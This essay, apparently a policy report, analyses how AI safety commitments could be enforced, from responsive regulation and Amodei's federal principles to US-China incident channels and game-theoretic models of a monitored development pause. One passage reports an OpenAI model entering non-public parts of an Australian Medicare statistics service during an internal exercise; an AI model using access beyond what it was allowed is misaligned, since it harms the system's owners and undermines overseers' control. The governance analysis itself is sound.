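A regulator doesn't usually know in advance which companies are willing to comply. If it treats all of them as cheats, the willing ones may become grudging and do only what the rules strictly demand. If it only persuades, the unwilling ones take advantage. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite propose that regulators start gently and escalate only when a company fails to respond.

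Ayres and Braithwaite picture a regulator's responses as a pyramid. At the base, where most cases should end, officials persuade. Above that come warning letters, civil fines, criminal charges, license suspension and, at the top, permanent loss of the license. A company that starts to cooperate moves back down. The regulator in effect plays a forgiving version of the reciprocal strategies in repeated games, and learns from each company's response how willing it is to cooperate.

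The penalty at the top of the pyramid affects how companies respond to the mild measures at the base. Suppose a safety measure costs a developer $100 million. The developer can ignore a letter from the regulator if the worst that can follow is a $3 million fine. If it expects continued refusal to end in a block that costs it $780 million, it does better to comply when the letter arrives, and the regulator never has to use the block. The regulator can also avoid explicit threats if companies already know about the penalty, which fits Short and Toffel's finding that surveillance helped companies keep their commitments and explicit threats did not.

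By this standard, penalties under the American state laws don't escalate far enough. The letter is followed by a fine of $1 million, then perhaps one of $3 million, and a determined company can treat both as a cost of doing business. The EU has more steps, including the power to restrict sales.

But escalating enforcement step by step takes time. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain their models, and its formal investigations were not due to begin until December at the earliest. A developer could gain more in those two months than the six-week lead that Amodei calls very substantial. Regulators would need to be able to skip the early steps when a breach could become decisive within weeks.

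### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's November proposal would give American regulators stronger powers. In June he called for compulsory tests for risks such as biological weapons and loss of control, and for government power to block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes his five new principles for a federal law, which would apply only to companies at or near the front of the race.

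| Principle | What the law would require | Effect on a company tempted to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use; disclosure of serious incidents | Breaches are easier to detect |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with power to block releases and internal training | Detection is likelier, and a block removes the gain |
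| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders inside the company with access like an employee's | Breaches are easier to detect |
| Speed limit | A wait before a much more capable model can help improve the next one | A new model gives less of a head start |
| Pacing | No training or release beyond set levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security | A block removes the gain |

The newest idea is the speed limit, which is meant to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). If the company had no AI help during the wait, a 90-day limit would set it back about 45 days for each new model.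 The actual setback would be smaller, because the company could keep using its previous model.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, about a fifth as long as the one it wants the law to require. It also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In September, Amodei had not committed Anthropic to slowing down alone, so these steps are better evidence of good faith than anything the company said then. They are what one would expect from a conditional cooperator, which will do a little alone and more if the law binds its rivals. But Amodei describes the steps as experiments, so Anthropic can drop them. Their cost to the company is also uncertain, since its share price was up about 8 percent early on the day of the announcement.

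A speed limit is also hard to police. Under Anthropic's version, staff can use the new model for safety and security work during the wait, but not for research meant to make future models more capable. The same experiment may serve both purposes, so an inspector would have to see what researchers asked the model to do and judge why they asked. This is one reason the limit depends on evaluators inside the company.

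Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei wants the federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. Companies often object that this would give them 50 sets of rules. So far the three state laws are similar enough to limit the problem, and Illinois will designate federal rules that companies can follow to meet its own requirements, provided those rules are at least equivalent, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Amodei also says that a company that obeys the new law should still have to pay for harm it causes through carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees with him about both state laws and liability.

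### Whom would the rules serve?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Axios reported in December that David Sacks had applied the term to Amodei's November plan. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. These charges are separate because an exemption would let the companies settle the terms of a slowdown among themselves, while a law would leave the terms to Congress, although the companies would lobby over them.

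Regulatory capture can make rules too strict or too weak. Leading companies might want strict rules that newcomers can't afford to follow. Amodei's proposal leaves little room for this because it exempts companies far from the frontier, although a newcomer would face the full cost of compliance as it caught up. A waiting period like Anthropic's would also slow the leader first, because it applies only to models that advance the frontier.

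Experience so far better supports the concern that rules will be too weak. Legislators in two states cut their largest fines by 90%, whoever asked for the changes. The people who set Amodei's capability thresholds and license his testers would face the same pressure, and most people who understand the subject have worked for AI companies or may want to.

To keep companies from capturing their regulator, Ayres and Braithwaite propose that public interest groups see the same information as the regulator, sit in on its negotiations with the company and have the same right to take the company to court. For AI, the groups would have to keep dangerous technical details secret, and companies might capture them too. But a developer would then have to win over both the regulator and the groups, and the groups could expose a regulator that had been captured.

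### When the state wants less restraint

In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, the government wanted less caution than the company did. The case for coercion so far assumes that the government is the more cautious of the two.

The Pentagon took its business elsewhere and also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defense contracts. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked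 the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

A developer needs that ability to enforce any safeguard on how customers use its models. If it can lose government business by keeping a restriction, the penalty in Becker's calculation falls on being careful rather than on breaking rules. Its rivals can see this and may decide not to adopt similar limits.

Stronger regulators would have more ways to apply such pressure. An official who could block a training run might threaten to do so unless the developer dropped a restriction the government disliked. A law could make this harder by listing the safety grounds for a block, requiring evidence from licensed testers outside the government, and giving the company a quick court appeal. These protections would also slow some justified blocks, but without them a careful company would have as much reason to fear the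 regulator as a reckless one.

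## Why do informal promises carry less weight between states?

In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by arming rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbors, and that it owed compensation. The United States had already withdrawn from the case. When Nicaragua took the ruling to the UN Security Council, the United States vetoed the resolution, and it never paid. A domestic court can seize a company's bank account to collect damages, but the International Court of Justice had no such power over the United States.

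AI companies can go bankrupt, merge or leave the market, whereas the United States and China can each expect to deal with the other for decades. If that were enough to make promises reliable, the two states' promises should be more reliable than the companies'.

| What reputation needs | Leading American AI companies | The United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| A long future together | Likely, unless one fails or wins outright | Very likely, though individual leaders leave |
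| Few players | Five | Two main ones |
| Quick discovery of a breach | Staff change jobs, and most models eventually go on sale | Secrecy laws can hide a program for years |
| Others who will punish | Customers, recruits, governments | The rival, and allies who may not want to |
| Something to lose | Revenue and trust | Trade, and the other side's restraint |

Informal promises depend on breaches being discovered quickly, and this is the condition that most clearly fails between states. A government can classify a program, imprison people who talk about it and run it inside a laboratory that also does legitimate work. The longer a breach stays hidden, the less the threat of punishment deters a state, even if the two states will deal with each other for a long time. Trusting the wrong rival is also more dangerous for a state than for a company, because the state could lose a war rather than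 customers and may not get another chance to retaliate.

Informal promises between states are also weaker because the leaders who make them leave office, while the countries go on dealing with each other. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that in November 2026 President Trump told Xi Jinping in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge." Trump's term ends in January 2029, so that assurance has a known end date. A successor can drop even a written commitment. In 2018 Trump took the United States out of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, although inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to it.

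### Arming out of fear

Two states can end up in an arms race even if both want only to be safe. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) explained that this happens because much of what a state does to protect itself makes others less secure. Between the world wars, the British prime minister Ramsay MacDonald told the Japanese that nobody wanted Japan to be insecure, but a navy strong enough to guard Britain's shipping could also threaten other countries' trade, whatever Britain intended. A state that trusts its rival today still has to allow for a change of mind or a new government.

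Jervis uses the assurance game. In the first section's version, a developer that is careful alone earns 0 points, and care is the better choice if the other developer is more than 50 percent likely to be careful too. If a state would instead lose 8 points by being careful alone, because it could lose its independence, it has to be more than 90 percent sure that the other state will be careful. Two states that are less sure than that will race, even though neither has become more aggressive and both would still keep a bargain they trusted.

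According to Jervis, the danger depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether outsiders can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. If defense is easier, a state can survive being cheated, so it can risk trusting its rival. If defensive preparations look different, it can protect itself without alarming anyone. Jervis calls a world in which attack is easier and the preparations look alike "doubly dangerous". AI meets the second condition, since a state can use the same data center to design medicines and to search for flaws in a rival's military networks, but nobody yet knows whether advanced AI will favor attackers.

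A rival's buildup is therefore poor evidence that it would refuse a bargain. A frightened conditional cooperator builds up too.

### Holding out for better terms

James Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that a long future helps states enforce an agreement but makes it harder for them to reach one. A patient state cares more about later punishment, so it is more likely to keep its word. But it also has more reason to hold out for better terms, because it will live with them for longer.

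Suppose one possible deal gives state A 4 points a round and state B 2, and another gives A 2 and B 4. Until they agree, they race and get 1 each. A can accept the worse deal now, or wait one more round in case B gives in. If *δ* is A's discount factor, waiting is better when the chance that B gives in next round is above

(1 − *δ*)/(2*δ*).

With a discount factor of 0.5, a state gains by holding out only if its chance of success is above 50 percent. At 0.9, anything above about 6 percent is enough. An impatient state has less reason to hold out, but it would break the deal. If cheating still earns 5 points, the state with the smaller share keeps its word only if its discount factor is at least 0.75, and at that level holding out is already worthwhile with a one-in-six chance of success.

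An equal split would avoid the standoff, but the two sides may not agree on what counts as equal. If the United States and China both froze their AI at its present level, the United States would keep its lead. If they agreed to have the same number of advanced chips, China would gain.

### Do states keep their agreements?

Despite these difficulties, states keep most of the treaties they sign. The lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes, in *On Compliance* (1993), treat this as normal. States negotiate treaties to suit their interests, officials follow established rules because recalculating every decision takes time and effort, and governments generally accept that they ought to keep their word. When a state falls short, the usual reasons are that the text is ambiguous, the government lacks the money or skill to comply, or change takes time. The remedies are then clearer rules, open reporting and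 practical help. Chayes and Chayes consider sanctions costly and mostly ineffective.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that high compliance may only mean that treaties require little. They measure a treaty's *depth* by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. The 1971 treaty against putting nuclear weapons on the seabed, for instance, has an excellent compliance record, but the nuclear powers had little wish to put them there. Each side has more to gain by cheating on a deeper treaty, so deeper treaties need larger penalties.

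Both accounts predict few violations, so counting them can't settle this dispute. A better test would compare treaties that require equally large changes but differ in enforcement. Ronald Mitchell came close in *Regime Design Matters* (1994), a study of rules against oil pollution by tankers. One set limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, where hardly anyone was watching, and many ships ignored it. Another required expensive equipment that kept oil out of the ballast water or reduced the waste from cleaning tanks. Nearly all the tankers it covered complied, because a ship without the equipment had trouble getting certified and could be stuck in port. The costlier rule had the better record, which favors Downs and colleagues, but it was also clearer and easier to check, as Chayes and Chayes would recommend.

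The other difficulty is that states choose which treaties to join, as chemical companies chose whether to join Responsible Care. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that had accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against currency restrictions were less likely to impose them. Jana von Stein replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that most of this effect disappears after correcting for the kind of government that signs. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins, using a different method, still found the effect. The best evidence would come from cases where keeping a treaty suddenly became much harder for states that had already joined.

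### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since March 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons, but it provides for no inspections. A country that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three sponsors, had a veto.

Around the time the treaty was being completed, the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons work. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical and biotechnology enterprise. Biopreparat and military laboratories together came to employ tens of thousands of people, who developed antibiotic-resistant strains of disease and built the capacity to produce anthrax by the ton.

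In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but some respected Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. The biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues later visited the city and mapped where the victims had been. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) showed that most had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the military site. Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat director, had already described the Soviet biological weapons program after defecting to Britain in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin had admitted its existence in 1992.

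If A and B play the game once a year, a state profits from a breach that stays hidden for 17 years unless its discount factor is at least 0.96. By the time Yeltsin admitted the breach, the leader who had signed the treaty was dead and the Soviet Union had dissolved. Washington responded mainly by helping to pay for converting the laboratories to peaceful work.

The Soviet Union's violation of the Biological Weapons Convention fits Downs and colleagues' account better than one based on ambiguity or lack of means, neither of which caused it. The treaty was shallow for some countries and deep for others. The Soviet Union still had a large offensive program to give up, whereas Britain had ended its own in the 1950s and President Nixon had renounced America's in 1969.

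It is less clear whether Moscow would have complied if it had trusted Washington. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were cheating too. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff has argued that American intelligence encouraged this belief by giving Moscow false reports of a secret US program. Alibek says he changed his mind only in December 1991, when he toured American sites and found nothing. His account suggests that earlier inspections might have helped. But the Soviet program went well beyond what was needed to match a rival, and it continued under Mikhail Gorbachev while relations with the West were improving. Inspections alone might not have stopped a government that wanted the weapons anyway.

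### Eighty-one years without a nuclear attack

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and no court or inspector enforces that restraint. Scholars disagree about why it has lasted.

In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Nina Tannenwald argues that American leaders came to see using the bomb as unacceptable, not just unwise. In 1953, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wanted to break down what he called the "false distinction" between nuclear and other weapons. In *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), T. V. Paul argues for a weaker kind of restraint, in which leaders hold back to protect their country's reputation and avoid setting a precedent, but could abandon the tradition given enough reason.

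Deterrence, the most severe kind of enforcement, is the simplest explanation for restraint between nuclear powers. It explains less about why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, or the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, since their opponents could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, although each superpower had to consider how the other would react. Nuclear weapons may also have had little military use in those wars. Luck also played some part. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at American ships until another officer talked him out of it.

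American public opinion offers little support for a taboo on using nuclear weapons. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino (2017) asked Americans to imagine a war in which a nuclear strike would kill two million Iranian civilians and save 20,000 American soldiers. A clear majority approved of the strike. But the public doesn't make that decision, and people may answer a survey more casually than a president would order a strike.

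On any of these explanations, it helps that the whole world would know about a nuclear attack within hours and every nuclear power could respond. By contrast, the Soviet Union hid its breach of the ban on biological weapons in laboratories that looked like vaccine plants. Skipping safety work or secretly training a more capable AI is much closer to the Soviet program, so the nuclear record gives little reason to expect an unverified promise about AI to last.

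### The line between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held a formal dialogue on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start new talks on AI safety. On September 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held the first AI dialogue under their trade consultations that month (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After Xi visited Washington later that week, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two countries would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold the next round of the dialogue in November.

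The November round may not have happened. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article of November 24, still described it as scheduled for that month, and there has been no public sign since that it took place. Trump and Xi did discuss AI in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails", a phrase that commits neither country to anything specific. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

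The channel remains vague. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not specify who would staff it, which incidents would count or what either side should do after an alert. The governments also use different names for the talks. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) explains that the White House calls them a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and says both leaders chose that term. Beijing's statements refer to artificial intelligence. Chayes and Chayes blame this kind of ambiguity for broken agreements. One side could stay silent about an incident because it sincerely thought the agreement didn't cover it.

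Some people in China have noticed the problem. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an October post from a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, suggested that the November talks define what counts as a major risk and settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if a country fails to report one. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that the two sides had left specific questions for November because time was very short in September.

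These agreements are shallow by Downs and colleagues' measure. A warning line doesn't require either country to slow down, and both armed forces would probably want people involved in major operations anyway. Even perfect compliance would therefore be little evidence that the two governments could keep a promise to hold back.

More demanding terms would set off the bargaining that Fearon describes. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that Bessent said in May he did not think there would be AI talks if China were ahead, and that the United States would start from its own practices and values and then "roll those out to the world". Washington kept chip controls out of its September proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), and tightened them three days before the Shenzhen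 meeting. A foreign ministry spokesperson said Beijing wants the United Nations to be the main channel for global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). If America expects its lead to grow and China expects to catch up, both have a reason to wait.

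### When would a warning help?

In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a statistics service run by Australia's Medicare system. If it had entered a Chinese ministry's network instead, Chinese officials would have had to decide quickly whether it was an accident or an attack. A prompt message from the US government could have helped them decide.

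How much the channel helped would depend on who else might send a message claiming an accident. Suppose Beijing thinks that 20 percent of intrusions are deliberate attacks, and that Washington reports 90 percent of its accidents but also falsely describes 30 percent of its attacks as accidents. Beijing's estimate of the chance of an attack should then fall to about 8 percent if a message comes and rise to about 64 percent if none does. A channel therefore makes silence more alarming, which is dangerous if the silence only means that a company hasn't yet told its own government. If attackers claim to be having an accident as often as honest governments do, Beijing learns nothing from the message.

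Al-Sayed (2026) notes in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that the usual model for the AI channel is the pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987. The centers are staffed around the clock, and for most of their history they carried routine notices that other agreements defined in detail, such as notices of missile launches. Officials on both sides knew what a normal message looked like before a crisis came. The AI channel has no such routine yet. China has also left calls unanswered, as when its defense minister declined to speak to the American defense secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

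Reporting an incident has a drawback too, because it shows a rival what a country's models can do and where its controls are weak. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials favor the talks partly because they offer insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can take that as a reason to disclose less.

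If two governments were each willing to hold back as long as the other did, a working channel for reporting accidents could still prevent a false alarm from ending their restraint. It could also give officials some evidence of each other's honesty before they had to rely on it for more. It would not restrain a government that preferred to race, because it would not change the payoffs. Such a government could promptly report every accident while building more powerful AI in secret, and it would have no accident to report from the secret work unless something went wrong.

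## What would make an AI agreement between rival states hold?

Suppose the United States and China went beyond their incident channel and agreed to pause the development of more capable AI. Each prefers a joint pause to a joint race, but each suspects the other of planning to race in secret. No court can make them keep their word, so the agreement has to be *self-enforcing*, meaning that each state prefers keeping it to breaking it, given how the other would respond to a breach.

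### Narrow treaties and shallow ones

The economist Scott Barrett worked out what agreements between states need in order to hold by studying environmental treaties, which no third party can enforce (Barrett 1994, *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*). *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) sets two conditions: no country can gain by staying out of the treaty, and no member can gain by breaking it. Members must also be willing to carry out the punishment they threaten, even if they could meet after a breach and agree to overlook it.

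Suppose a country that holds back loses 10 points but gives every country, including itself, 6 points. If two countries both hold back, each gets 6 + 6 − 10 = 2. If one of them then races, the other gets −4 by holding back alone and 0 by racing too, so its threat to race in response is believable. If three countries all hold back, each gets 8. If one of them then races, the other two get 2 each if they keep holding back and 0 each if they both race too. They will keep holding back, and the country that races gets 12 instead of 8.

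With these payoffs, only two countries will hold back, whether the world has three countries or 200. All 200 would hold back only if each country's restraint gave each of the others no more than about 0.05 points. Every country would then give up 10 points for a net gain of about 0.05. Treaties therefore tend to have either a few members who give up a lot or many members who gain little.

Some economists think this is too pessimistic. Karp and Simon (2012) argue that the result comes from the examples economists had used, and identify conditions under which a large group can hold together even when the stakes are high. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, find that a small group can grow over time if its members cooperate only partially. But they find a trade-off between narrow, deep agreements that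 last and broad, shallow ones that do not.

A pause between the United States and China alone would avoid the problem, because in Barrett's model two countries can always believe each other's threat to resume development. The problem returns once a third country can build dangerous AI.

Chayes and Chayes may be right that states generally keep the treaties they sign. Barrett replies that no norm obliges a state to sign one. The most harm a member can do by cheating is to behave as if it had left, so a threat strong enough to keep states in the treaty also deters them from cheating. In the simplest version of the model, a treaty therefore can't hold any more countries even if every member is sure to comply.

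### Inspections that give away secrets

Inspections are the obvious remedy when two states fear secret cheating. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states seldom agree to them, even though arming is so expensive. In their model, the two sides could always reach a deal if inspectors learned only whether a state was complying, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state that started to arm would be no better off than without a deal, and until then both sides would save the cost of an arms race.

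In practice, inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. An agreement therefore has to give them enough access to reassure their own side without revealing too much about the state they inspect. Sometimes no level of access does both.

Coe and Vaynman's starkest case is Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs by 1996 but hoped to resume them. The United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. Saddam lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and the office that concealed the weapons programs also ran his personal security. Iraq obstructed inspectors at these sites, and senior American officials concluded that it was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman believe the 2003 invasion would not have happened without this conflict between transparency and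 security, but that is hard to know because Washington also wanted Saddam gone.

Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit battleships without inspectors because shipyards built them in the open over several years and spies could count them. Limits on aircraft and armies would have needed inspectors. Britain resisted inspections, partly because they would have revealed how few supplies it had.

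In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, by contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a class of land-based missiles. Satellites could not track these missiles because they were small and moved on mobile launchers. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, then realized it could not accept them on its own territory and later proposed more limited access. Inspectors would watch one missile factory with a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was the banned type, without revealing the technical details of other missiles made there. American officials knew that some violations might go undetected, but thought the sensor would catch enough.

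The INF Treaty provided for 13 years of inspections. The United States withdrew in 2019, long after the inspections had ended, and accused Russia of cheating. The treaty shows that negotiators can sometimes design an agreement that avoids the conflict between transparency and security, although this one took two rounds of talks and a change in Soviet attitudes.

Data centers, like battleships, are easy to see, but an outsider can't tell from the building whether the chips inside are running an existing model for customers or training a more dangerous one. Closer inspection could expose military work, commercial secrets or the model itself.

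### A pause with a clock

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how long a monitored pause could last. In the model, one country leads in AI and another is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through *diffusion*, which means picking up the leader's methods. Diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month and at first accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress.

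If the leader stops, the follower has less to copy as it gets closer, and must rely more on its own slower research. In a simplified version with steady research, the time it needs to catch up, divided by the original lead, is

(1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*)/*u*,

where *u* is progress from diffusion divided by progress from the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. If *u* is 4, the ratio is about 2, so a six-month lead takes about 12 months to close. Gan's full model also starts at 12 months.

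Now both countries agree to stop making their AI more capable while they continue safety research. Either can break the pause in secret. The payoffs in Gan's example form a prisoner's dilemma:

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1 each |

These numbers are based on several assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country and strategic control is worth 4. The countries share control equally unless one gets ahead unopposed. The risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing reduces a country's expected value by 0.8 and pausing reduces it by 0.2. A joint pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country.

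A country that discovers a breach in time can restart its own program. It has good reason to, since a race gives it 1 and waiting gives it 0.6. A cheat therefore gets 3.2 if nobody catches it in time and 1 if somebody does, compared with 2.5 for keeping the agreement. Cheating stops paying when the chance of timely detection is at least

(3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1) = 32 percent.

This is the same fraction as the lowest workable discount factor in the repeated game, but here it applies to the chance of detection instead of patience.

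This takes more monitoring when the response window, the time a country has to act before a breach becomes decisive, is shorter. Gan assumes that the follower's secret advance becomes decisive when the follower passes the paused leader. If monitoring uncovers a breach at an average rate of *m* per month, the chance of finding it within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). For that chance to reach 32 percent, *m* has to be at least 0.383/*w*.

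Both countries have to pay for monitoring, and neither will pay more than it gains from the pause. In the example, monitoring costs each of them 27*m*, and a joint pause is worth 1.5 more than a race. The agreement can therefore hold only if

27 × 0.383/*w* ≤ 1.5,

which means that the window has to be at least 6.89 months.

The window shrinks during the pause even if both countries obey. They keep installing chips to serve customers and do safety research, and a country that cheats could use those chips for secret development. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that four times as much of it makes research twice as fast. After 24 months, the follower would have 16 times its initial computing power. If it then cheated, its research would run four times as fast as at the start, while the leader's development remained paused.

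| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of the monitoring needed | Gain from pausing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | 1.5 |

The cost overtakes the gain at month 18.9. Monitoring could still deter a breach after that, but the two countries would rather race than pay for it. Changing one assumption at a time moves the date:

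| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| A country needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

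Matched safety research helps an agreement hold by making a joint pause safer. In Gan's model, it lowers the risk of catastrophe in the pause from 10 to 6.8 percent, which makes the pause worth more and cheating less attractive by comparison.

The pause in the example is due to end after 36 months. From month 31.8, the leader would restart on schedule before the follower could catch up. The model doesn't cover that situation, so the 31.8-month figure doesn't mark a breakdown in cooperation.

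In the last row of the table, the follower is still six months behind but would catch up in 4.4 months. If monitoring cost half as much, even this pair could begin a pause. Lower monitoring costs therefore matter most between close rivals, and the United States and China may become closer rivals than Gan's main example assumes.

### How much weight can the dates bear?

Gan's inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured what governments would gain from a pause or what monitoring would cost them. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group which itself proposes a five-year pause.

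Whether a pause holds depends heavily on how dangerous AI is assumed to be. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, full-speed development carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Given the risks this scenario implies, a country that caught its rival cheating would at first rather keep waiting than join the race. Its threat to restart development would not be credible until safety research had made a race less deadly. The pause could hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If full-speed development instead carries a 25 percent risk, the pause fails almost immediately, because the countries gain too little from it to justify the monitoring.

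The dates also depend on what counts as a decisive breach. A follower that cheated from the first day would pass the paused leader, but in Gan's scenario the leader would restart on schedule and still be first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. The follower gains from the breach only if it can use its temporary lead. The leader might cheat too, and the main example assumes that the follower would always have 12 months to respond. If growing computing power shortens that period too, the pause could end at month 12.4.

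The minimum monitoring deters a government whose payoffs resemble those in the table, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. To cut that chance to 10 percent at the start of the pause, each side would have to spend about 5.2 points on monitoring, more than three times what it gains from pausing. The minimum therefore offers little protection against a government that wants victory much more than its rival realizes.

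Joint racing also remains an equilibrium, however good the monitoring is, so each government still has to expect the other to choose the pause.

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses and leaves out the danger, described by Coe and Vaynman, that it exposes secrets. At the start of the pause, monitoring uses up 0.86 of the 1.5 points each country gains. If inspections also revealed secrets worth more than the remaining 0.64 points to either country, that country would refuse to begin the pause.

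The window for detecting secret research shrinks whenever computing power that could speed up that research keeps growing during a pause. This result is more reliable than any of the dates. Negotiators would miss it if they compared only the two countries' best models, because the gap between those models stays the same. They could slow this shrinking by limiting new chips, or set a detection standard that tightens every few months.

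### A draft treaty

One detailed proposal does allow for limits on new chips. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risk from AI. They want to halt progress toward superintelligence until it can be made safe, which may take decades. They concede that governments do not yet have the will to agree to this.

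The draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations it uses:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer discloses its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve |
| Above 10²⁴ | Ban |

The ban would have covered leading models even in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Developers could keep running their existing models but could not use more than 10²³ operations to train them further. The draft allows for exceptions, for example in medicine and self-driving cars.

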